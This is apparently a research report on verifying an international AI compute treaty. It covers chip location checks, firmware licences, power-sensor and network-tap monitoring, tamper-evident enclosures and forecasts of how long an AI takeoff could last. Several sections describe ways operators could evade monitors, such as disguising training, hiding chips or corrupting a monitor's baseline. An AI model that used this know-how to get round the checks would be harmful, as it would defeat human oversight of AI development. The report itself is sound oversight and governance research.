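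If the president signs the act at the end of December 2026, a 180-day period would end in late June 2027 and a one-year period in late December. At the current growth rate, the world's stock of AI computing power will increase by about 60% between those two dates. Most of the new chips will stay in the United States, where the act doesn't apply, but with the longer period companies could export the rest without any location verification mechanism for six more months.

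The longer deadline may matter less than the choice of mechanism. The committee's text allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and its examples include periodic audits at the buyer's site as well as location checks. Commerce decides which to require, and one is enough. The act could therefore take effect on time without any chip undergoing a timing test. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could hide things beforehand.

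The text also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". This keeps the deadline realistic, but this requirement can't push companies to develop anything new. A one-year deadline in a law like this is for adopting existing tools, so it gives almost no evidence of how quickly engineers could build better ones.

### Whether the requirement is feasible

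The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA had been much more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes the interview, quotes him as saying that the company's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA's representatives never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

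Foster's memory of private meetings isn't strong evidence, because it is unconfirmed and he wants the bill to pass. But public evidence also suggests that the mandate is feasible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters Alphabet already used something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centers. NVIDIA released Fleet Intelligence to all its data-center customers two months after the association's objection. Companies could also meet the mandate with on-site audits, so it was probably always feasible.

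The objection that location verification is untested was stronger. Alphabet's system protects the company's own chips from theft, so the people running the data center want it to work, whereas a smuggler would want it to fail. When Reuters asked NVIDIA whether its technology could prevent smuggling, the company would not say, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, went a little further, telling the Senate Banking Committee that Fleet Intelligence was a tool to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" but that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

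So the two sides may have been talking about different things. NVIDIA already has a system that locates the chips of cooperative owners. For a treaty, the system would also have to work against owners with a strong reason to cheat, and it is still unclear whether it will.

### How much of the time was engineering

About two and a half years passed between the 2024 proposal and NVIDIA's requirement. Engineering took up only part of that time. NVIDIA made the software generally available five months after announcing it. Work must have started before the announcement, but NVIDIA has not published a start date. If it started when lawmakers introduced the bill, it took about a year. It could have started earlier, because customers had ordinary reasons to want fleet monitoring.

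Five months to a year is fast, but NVIDIA was adding software to chips that could already sign messages, thanks to its years of work on confidential computing. Developers of a tamper-resistant operation counter would have no comparable earlier work to build on. The case therefore supports short estimates only for mechanisms that reuse existing hardware, such as the LessWrong post's one to two months for simple firmware or the one-year low end of Scher and Thiergart's range for firmware licences. It does not justify shortening the estimate of 31 to 39 months for a change to the die.

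The political process has taken longer. By early December 2026, the bill had spent almost 19 months in Congress, and its main requirement may not apply for another year after that. If Congress had passed the original version on the day it was introduced, its 180-day deadline would have fallen in November 2025, about six months before Fleet Intelligence was generally available. NVIDIA might have worked faster under a legal deadline, or Commerce might have accepted inspections in the meantime.

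Politics also seems to have sped up adoption. NVIDIA announced its requirement three days before Huang had to answer senators' questions about export controls and smuggling. At that hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill that it now seemed to favor. The timing suggests that the threat of a law and the publicity around smuggling brought about adoption in a few weeks, which six months of free availability had not done. A government that wanted quick adoption could probably get it by making sales depend on the software, since NVIDIA's customers have few good alternatives.

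In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that location checks would take two to four years, so the lower end of their range has just passed. A working system exists on schedule, but their estimate was for a system whose keys would be secure against a state, and it assumed emergency-level political support. Nobody has shown that NVIDIA's keys meet that standard, so the estimate may still prove right or too optimistic.

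### How far a treaty is from this

NVIDIA uses its system to check its own customers on behalf of one government. NVIDIA's software runs the checks, its certificates identify the chips, and its cloud stores the results. A buyer in Malaysia has to accept this arrangement to get the chips. But China would have no reason to accept it as proof of where American chips are, because an American company controls the certifying keys.

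Timing checks are easier to share than most verification mechanisms. China could run its own servers in several countries, send its own random numbers and measure the delays itself, and no American company could make the signals arrive early. The United States could do the same for chips in China. Both would still need a reason to believe that nobody had copied the keys at the factory or extracted them from the chips later. They would also have to decide what to do about Huawei's chips, which NVIDIA's system does not cover.

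The act has a similar gap because it applies to chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, not to chips that stay in the United States. It would also reach few chips in China, since NVIDIA has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there and one of the accompanying bills would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. If those shares stayed the same and every newly exported chip had a location check from the end of 2027, only about 16% of the world's computing power would be covered by mid-2030. The United States and China, which most need to convince each other that they are complying, would have almost no covered chips.

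Even a perfect location system would not reveal what the chips are doing. A company in China can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them over the internet, and every timing test will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. The United States is addressing this with separate rules on remote access, which NVIDIA says it is implementing worldwide. These rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. For a treaty that limits training, location is useful mainly because inspectors can use it to decide which buildings to visit and where to install devices that can monitor the work itself.

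## Adding verification to chips already installed

Almost none of the roughly 38 million H100-equivalents in the world's data centers have verification that a rival state would accept. To find out what these chips compute, not just where they are, the parties would have to add software, firmware or a separate device to machines already in use.

The table lists the options from quickest to slowest. Unless otherwise noted, the times are for first use at real sites, so covering the whole fleet would take longer. The order in the middle is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a deployment estimate for power sensors or network taps.

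| Option | What it can verify | Whose help it needs | Time | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed workload records | Which code and data a declared job used | The operator | "Near-term", no figure | Two companies were developing it in 2025 |
| Firmware licences | Nothing directly, but a chip stops without fresh approval | The chip maker | About a year | Published design |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | The operator | No estimate | Tests on single chips |
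| Network taps and re-running | Whether declared work explains the traffic | The operator, plus a site both sides trust | A few months for a demonstration | Design and simulation |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Whether anyone has opened the hardware | The operator and inspectors | 1–3 years | Products for small security chips |
| Auditable network card or management module | What a chip holds in memory and exchanges with others | The operator and makers of server parts | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Parts only |

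### Signed records of declared work

Confidential computing already lets a chip sign a statement about the software it loaded at startup. A workload record extends this to the job the chip runs. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were working on in 2025. Keys inside the server's main processor and its AI chip sign a record of the startup software. A temporary key then signs each piece of code and data the machine loads for the job. An auditor with the full log can check the signatures and confirm that the logged code ran on the logged data.

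The operator can do all this with existing chips and without the chip maker's help. But the record covers only jobs run this way, so another method has to show that the chips did nothing else.

Someone also has to read the log. In the simplest version, auditors read it by hand and see the developer's code and data, which a government would be very unlikely to allow a rival to do. Automatic checks would avoid this exposure, but they need more research. The logs are also large. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing one chip's operations takes about 10 kilobytes per second, so the logs for 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte per second, or 86 terabytes a day.

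In April 2026, Ansari thought workload attestation was better suited to small jobs on one chip than to whole training runs. That limit still applies to the Hopper chips already installed, because they can't encrypt the fast links between chips. The large training runs that matter most to a treaty are therefore the hardest to record on this hardware.

### Firmware that needs a licence

A licensed chip runs until it has used up the clock cycles its licence allows. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version. Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip, sets the number of cycles it may run, and includes a serial number and a regulator's signature. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 running at just under 2 billion cycles per second would use up in about six days.

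When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence issued for that chip and checks the signature. It also checks that the licence's serial number is higher than the last one used, so the owner can't use a licence twice. The firmware then adds the licensed cycles to the chip's allowance and counts the allowance down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

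This gives the verifier some leverage, though it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could make each renewal depend on evidence, such as signed workload records, that earlier use followed the rules. Petrie's design also allows several regulators to sign each licence, so the United States and China could both hold a key. That would be hard to accept because, with six-day licences, either government could shut down the other's data centers within a week by withholding its signature.

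Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and deployment within a year. The firmware is probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits NVIDIA added to some chips in 2021, because it doesn't have to distinguish between types of work. According to Petrie, NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features the scheme needs, but they don't specify how much secure memory is free for recording used licences. NVIDIA would have to cooperate, because only it can sign the firmware.

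The maker could load the firmware onto new chips at the factory. Owners would have to install it on existing chips, and Petrie proposes making this a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. A chip can attest to its firmware version, so an inspector could confirm the update. But a hidden chip never gets the update and keeps running without a licence, so the scheme covers only the chips that owners present or inspectors find.

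### Power sensors

During training, a chip repeatedly runs a batch of data through the model, works out how to adjust the weights, and updates them. The update leaves a recognisable pattern in the electric current the chip draws. A verifier can record this pattern with its own sensor, clamped around the supply cable.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second side-channel samples from an NVIDIA H200 running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, running a finished model, and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training in four ways. A hardened classifier caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises, each of which was new to it.

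A verifier who uses such a classifier has to guess in advance what disguised training might look like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoided this by modelling only the permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. Its monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within ordinary use of an H200, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

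The method needs a complete and unfalsified recording of the permitted work on the operator's own chip. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on almost the whole time that work was running. A corrupted recording was worse, because the monitor could miss training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

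False alarms would also be a problem at scale. At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it comes from a single alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would overwhelm inspectors if they followed up every alarm. They might be able to ignore isolated alarms, since a large secret training run would make many chips behave oddly at the same time. Nobody has tested this. Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

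Still, these results are better than the field expected. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying a state's chip use from power readings would probably be difficult, though perhaps feasible with temporary access to the code. The sensors are ordinary laboratory equipment, so most of the time will probably go to showing that the method works on whole racks of chips running real workloads.

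### Network taps and a trusted cluster

Servers that train a model together exchange data constantly, and a tap can copy or hash that data as it passes through a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes comparing the intercepted data with what the operator says the chips were doing.

The operator declares a job, including its code, its data and the model's starting weights. While the job runs, the tap records samples of the traffic. The verifier later picks some of these samples, and the operator sends the files behind them to a small cluster that both sides trust. That cluster reruns the relevant part of the job and checks whether it produces the same traffic. The verifier learns the result without needing to see the files.

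*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for a related device. The device sits at the edge of the data center and hashes all data that enters or leaves, mainly to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the building. Simple optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals to check, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The same researchers are separately developing taps for the traffic between servers.

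The trusted cluster can be fairly small because the verifier checks a random sample. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one misreported record, however many records there are. A cluster that repeated a thousandth of the work of a 100,000-chip site would need about 100 similar chips.

Repeating a job exactly is hard because chips round their results, and the rounding can change with the order in which they add numbers. Two runs of the same job may therefore differ slightly even if nobody cheated. The trusted cluster would probably need the same type of chip and the same software settings. Cankaya and colleagues think this problem is solvable, and point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a large commercial model's computations repeatable.

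They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. The demonstration could consist of one server, one tap and one checking machine. So far they have a design and a software simulation that handled 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans up network traffic at 100 gigabits per second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

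The chip maker doesn't have to take part, but the operator does, because every outside connection needs a tap and inspectors have to confirm that there are no others. The trusted cluster may take longer than the taps, since rivals would have to agree on who builds it, where it is located and who guards it. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

### Seals, cameras and enclosures

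Sensors and taps are useful only if they stay where inspectors put them. Nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

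Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt such methods to AI servers and have a tamper-evident enclosure ready to deploy in one to three years. The engineers would first study how technicians maintain the servers, then combine seals, locks and cameras, and pay outsiders to try to defeat the result. Data centers already have cameras, which helps. A more advanced enclosure would have a conductive mesh in its walls and derive a secret key from the mesh's exact electrical properties. Cutting the wall would change those properties and destroy the key, so the device could no longer sign its reports.

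An enclosure provides no information about the work done inside it. It also has to let out heat from chips that draw up to 1,200 watts each and allow technicians to replace broken parts. Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit around a particular circuit board, but they have to be opened more often.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate from Meta's training of Llama 3 that an unexpected hardware failure occurs about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a sealed server with eight chips would have a failure every 260 days, and a sealed rack with 72 chips would have one every 29 days. An inspector might therefore have to attend a repair at every rack every month. The alternative is to seal in some spare chips and let the software work around the broken ones.

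IBM and Private Machines sell security processors with the highest US government rating for protection against tampering, but these processors are far smaller and run far cooler than AI accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues list TamperSec's enclosures among the proposed solutions for accelerators.

### A new network card or management module

Petrie and Aarne prefer to retrofit servers by replacing an existing part. The network card is the most promising candidate because an auditable card could monitor both what the AI chip holds in memory and what it sends to other servers. Replacing the card is difficult because its speed affects the whole cluster's performance, and because the largest cloud companies have built their own networking systems around their own cards. Petrie and Aarne think these companies could switch, but at considerable cost.

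The server management module, a small plug-in board that handles tasks such as monitoring power, is easier to replace because many servers have a standard socket for it. A slow module would not hold up the AI chip's work. But the main flow of data doesn't pass through it, so a verifier would have less reason to trust what it reports.

A card on the main data path could count the operations behind a model, even when thousands of chips contribute. Each card would keep a list of the chips whose work may have influenced the data it holds, with an operation count for each chip. It would send this list along with the data, and the receiving card would merge it with its own, keeping the higher count for each chip.

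Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the cards passed on only a running total, A's card would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A list of counts for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

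### Telling training from use by hashing the weights

A much simpler log is already enough to tell whether chips are training a model or only running one, because training keeps changing the model's weights. Petrie and Aarne describe the basic method, in which a device takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random times and securely stores a hash of each.

Suppose an operator declares that 1,000 H100s will spend 30 days running one finished model. Once an hour, at a random moment, a card in each server hashes the weights in the chips' memory. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a server's 720 hashes from the 30 days take up only 23 kilobytes. All 720 match the hashes of the declared model if the declaration is true, but almost none do if the chips spent the month training.

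Suppose that 648 of the hashes match and 72 don't. The chips were holding other weights about 10% of the time, give or take two percentage points. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 1,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, so any training used at most about 2.6 × 10²³. That is below the 10²⁴ at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training, but above the 10²² at which it requires approval and monitoring.

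The random timing makes it hard to fit secret training between the checks. If the chips trained only 1% of the time, the chance that all 720 checks missed it would be 0.99⁷²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

A mismatch doesn't prove a violation, since the operator may have switched to another finished model. After a mismatch, the inspectors would ask for the stored weights that produced two successive hashes, along with the code and data behind the change, and use the trusted cluster to reproduce it. In months without a mismatch they would need only the hashes, so the developer would keep its weights secret.

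Two practical problems remain. The card has to know which part of the memory holds the weights, because other parts change constantly as the model answers requests. It also has to be able to read the memory, and as of April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from doing so. Petrie and Aarne thought NVIDIA might have to modify the feature to allow this. Unless that has changed, an operator would need NVIDIA's help to use both this log and signed workload records on the same chip.

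### The FlexHEG roadmap

Petrie and Aarne divide the development of a complete FlexHEG into four projects and estimate the labour for each.

| Project | Work | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt existing methods to AI servers | 2–10 |
| Trustworthy processor | Study existing network cards | 2–4 |
| | Design an open processor block | 10–40 |
| Accurate record of the computation | Create a description language and ways to check it | About 20 |
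| | Build tools that translate chip code into it | About 4 |
| Automatic checking of rules | Basic rules, such as operation limits | 4 |
| | More sophisticated rules | 10 or more |

With basic rules only, the low estimates add up to 2 + 2 + 10 + 20 + 4 + 4 = 42 person-years. The high estimates, including the sophisticated rules, add up to at least 10 + 4 + 40 + 20 + 4 + 4 + 10 = 92 person-years, because the last item is "10 or more". A team of 30 could finish in about 1.4 to 3.1 years if the work could be divided evenly, but it can't be, because each project relies on results from the one before.

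Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. They expect deployment within two to four years if integration is straightforward, which would mean between late 2028 and late 2030 for a project that began now. The difficulty depends partly on how often technicians need to open the servers and whether the processor can keep up with rapid changes in the chip's memory. If integration is hard, chip makers would have to build the mechanism into new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that these would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the start of that work, to displace older chips in frontier AI development.

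IFP has published a second cost estimate, of about $30 million for a three-year public research program. At $300,000 per engineer per year, that would pay for 100 person-years, slightly more than the top of Petrie and Aarne's range. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the IFP essay refers readers to its author's own FlexHEG reports.

The IFP program would end with a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry would then have to turn into a product. If the program started now, the prototype would be ready around the end of 2029, leaving a year for production and installation before the end of Petrie and Aarne's range. Four years therefore looks more realistic than two, unless chip makers take part from the start.

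### Whether FlexHEG work has stalled

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* claims that FlexHEG projects have stalled, which is about right for the complete device. In a talk called *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) divided the design into six components, including a perimeter with sensors, a mechanism that disables the chip, and encrypted links between chips. These components were "still not all completely solved". The original plan was to demonstrate the design with an existing NVIDIA processor, but the later work described here includes no such demonstration.

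Research on the parts has continued, though. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measured power at high resolution, and the two H200 studies from autumn 2026 have since taken that method much further. Cankaya and colleagues presented their network device at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed putting thousands of small licence-checking circuits in each new chip. This wouldn't help with old chips, but it shows that one of the main FlexHEG authors was still working on the problem.

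Most recent progress has been on devices that monitor a chip from outside, which do not need a FlexHEG processor. That probably makes a limited retrofit more likely and a full FlexHEG less urgent. The original goal of deploying FlexHEG at large scale by 2027 can no longer be met, because even a two-year project would finish in late 2028.

### Which methods suit untrusted chips

Baker and colleagues sort verification methods into six layers, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence that a state is complying. A rival has no good reason to trust the built-in security features of chips already installed. This lack of trust matters a great deal for the first layer but hardly affects the last three.

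| Layer | Fit with untrusted chips | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Poor, as owners may have to replace insecure chips | A way to verify workload code despite attempts to obscure it, a way to check a chip against its design, and open security designs that chip makers adopt |
| Network taps | Good, though the strongest versions need redesigned parts near the chip | Suitable taps, a way to show from traffic that only the declared work ran, and trusted clusters |
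| Power and other analog sensors | Good | Suitable sensors, predictions of the power a job should use, tests for deceptive code and data, and tamper-proof server enclosures |
| Whistleblower programs | Independent of the chips | Evidence that enough insiders would come forward |
| Interviews with staff | Independent of the chips | Evidence that interviewers can detect lies |
| National intelligence | Independent of the chips | Findings that third parties can check |

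In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get around all of the on-chip and off-chip layers until much more of this research was complete. The power studies have since made some progress on sensors. The personnel layers need little preparation, so governments could begin with those and add taps and sensors as they become ready.

Taps and power sensors also complement each other. A tap shows what data the chips exchanged, and a power sensor gives a rough idea of how much they computed. A chip that runs secret work without communicating might escape the tap, but it would still draw power. If a site's declared jobs explain its traffic but only 80% of its power use, inspectors know that the other 20% needs explaining.

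### Moving chips to monitored sites and switching them off

Governments could also start verification without any new device. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site and submit a register of the chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their existing owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

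The limit of 16 follows from the treaty's limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. But it would cover a single 72-chip NVIDIA rack, or three eight-chip servers in the same building, so it would affect many universities and medium-sized companies.

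Inspectors at the declared sites could use any of the methods above as they became available. Where inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the treaty requires the operator to power them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. This is much easier than verifying a workload, since a hall of switched-off chips draws almost no power and gives off almost no heat. As a middle course, the treaty also lets inspectors limit the connections between chips so that they can run finished models but can't easily train new ones.

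Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large sites in days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters could take longer, because the receiving sites may need more power and cooling. Chips that will stay off don't need either, so governments could put them in guarded storage first. The plan is weakest for very small clusters, because they are hard to find.

This approach would be expensive. New chips cost about $17,000 per H100-equivalent and last around five years, so switching off a tenth of the fleet would idle hardware that costs roughly $13 billion a year. People and companies that use AI would probably lose much more. Scher and colleagues also accept that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse to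 admit foreign inspectors, so the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, which other parties may consider unfair.

The number of chips that would have to stay off also depends on which uses the parties consider safe. Scher and colleagues would let chips go on running existing models, because in August 2025 those models didn't seem capable of doing much to bring superintelligence closer. Models have improved a lot since then. If the parties decided that today's models could do dangerous research on their own, inspectors would have to check whether anyone was training new models and also monitor what existing ones were working on. Scher and colleagues consider the second task much harder, so more chips might have to stay off.

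Slow hardware development would prolong all of this. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure on-chip mechanisms and thought developing them would take another two to five years. They hoped that adding them to existing chips would then take one to two years, if governments were already tracking the chips. The total is three to seven years, so a chip put into storage at the start could be close to obsolete before anyone could verify its use.

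## How long takeoff lasts in published models

Unless an agreement stopped AI development completely, AI would keep improving while engineers built and installed the verification hardware. How far it would get depends on when takeoff begins and how long it lasts, which are easy to confuse. A forecaster could expect takeoff to start in 2035 and last six months, or to start next year and last a decade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other meanings of "timelines", including the time until AI affects the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

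Most of the durations below come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its forecasters use these milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code |
| Superhuman coder | AI does the work of the company's best programmer, 30 times faster and in many copies (slightly stronger than an automated coder) |
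| Superhuman AI researcher | AI does the work of the best human AI researcher, so the company no longer needs human ones |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI is better than the best human AI researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is better than the best professionals by twice the margin that separates them from the median, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

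### The forecast behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated that going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about a year. For each step, they guessed how long human researchers would need without help from AI or any more chips. They then guessed how much AI would speed up the work, and simulated the step with the speed-up growing as the work progressed.

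| Step | Humans alone (median) | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5× rising to 25× | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× rising to 250× | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250× rising to 2,000× | 0.16 years |

The four-year figure leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. The three calendar times add up to nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is longer because each step could take far longer than its median. The 80% range runs from three months to more than 70 years.

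Research speeds up much less than programming does. A superhuman coder might get code written 100 times faster, but experiments would still need time on the chips and people would still have to choose which ones to run, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that research overall would go five times faster.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. The 25× figure rests partly on a poll of six AI safety researchers and two surveys, one of eight current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and one of five people from leading AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland dropped a separate method, which multiplied together the speedups from all the ways AI researchers could save time, because its result of 417× felt too high. Forecasters at FutureSearch, whom they also consulted, gave longer times of 0.55 years and one year for the first two steps.

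### Returns to research when compute is fixed

Models of takeoff disagree mostly about how quickly research gets harder. If a company has a fixed number of chips, it can improve its AI only through better software. The easiest improvements usually come first, so later ones are harder to find, but better AI also does research faster. The parameter r describes which effect is stronger. It is the number of times the AI's research speed doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

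Kokotajlo and Lifland made a rough estimate of r. They assumed that humans would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher and five more to match its best, and that this second step would make research five times faster. Total effort would then grow from 10 years to 15, or 0.58 doublings, while research speed would double 2.3 times, so r, the ratio of the two, would be about 4. If the second step took ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about how long humans would need for one step.

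Once AI does all the research, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. To double its research speed, the AI has to multiply the total effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before, but the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
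|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 30% shorter | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 5 years |
| About 0.8 | 20% longer | 45 months | 13 years |

Doublings six to ten take less than three months in total if r is 2, but more than nine years if r is 0.8, even though AI is doing all the work. Real progress wouldn't follow either pattern forever, because software must have some limit. More chips would speed up progress in all three cases.

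Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate without more chips, based on evidence from past algorithms. They consider two other obstacles: the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the computing power that experiments use. They think there may be ways around both but don't show that a company would find them.

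### A longer takeoff in the later model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the earlier forecast. It centres on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the model, automating coding helps less and less as a company runs out of computing power for experiments, so further acceleration depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves and how fast good ideas get harder to find. Unlike the earlier forecast, the model also includes growth in the supply of chips.

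With Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves (the bottom row of the table above). But the settings are very uncertain. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast. Some simulated takeoffs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while others stall until the company gets more chips.

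With these settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance in less than three years. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This adjustment moved the median from above three years to between one and three, so the final estimate depends about as much on Lifland's judgement of what was missing as on the model.

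In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training runs a company needs to put software improvements into a working model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also adjusted the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI by hand. Halstead set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays that a simple model misses. Halstead also gave each simulation a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal odds, because AI could eventually speed up chip production too.

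### Years of progress squeezed into one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measure takeoff by how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen within one year. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. They conclude that the year would probably bring more than three years' worth of progress, and that more than ten years' worth is somewhat unlikely.

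Their result depends on r, the initial speed-up and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. To estimate those limits, they interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain AI software could become, and asked reviewers to check the answers. In reply to a critic, one author conceded that the true uncertainty about the limits was much wider than the range they simulated, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

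The AI Futures Project's forecasters prefer to measure taste directly. They also find it less natural to convert improvements in AI into an equivalent number of extra workers, as Davidson and Houlden do. Both approaches have the basic problem that all the data come from human-led research.

Three years of AI progress in one year would fall far short of superintelligence as the AI 2027 forecast defines it, which humans alone would need more than a century of research to reach. It could still make a treaty's limits on computing power outdated.

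### When chips and investment set the pace

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models takeoff as an economic process. More computing power and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and investors decide how much of that output to reinvest in computing power and research. Expanding quickly costs extra, so investment can't jump straight to the level that would otherwise be most profitable.

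According to the AI Futures Project, *GATE* reaches human-level general AI in 2034 with its median settings. That is an arrival date, so it can't be listed as a takeoff duration. *GATE* also covers the period after full automation, but the AI Futures Project notes that *GATE*'s developers don't claim it models that period well.

If software stopped improving, takeoff would depend on getting more chips. The world's stock of chips currently doubles every nine months. At that rate, if the next milestone needed ten times as much computing power, the stock would take about 30 months to grow that much. A thousandfold increase would take about seven and a half years. One company could go faster by buying a larger share of the world's chips, but only until it owned most of them.

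The AI Futures Model gives a similar result when returns to research are low. The two kinds of model therefore differ more on how likely a software-driven takeoff is than on how a slow takeoff would work.

### When takeoff begins

Forecasts of when takeoff will start have moved by years within a few months, in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) forecast a superhuman coder in March 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

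| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

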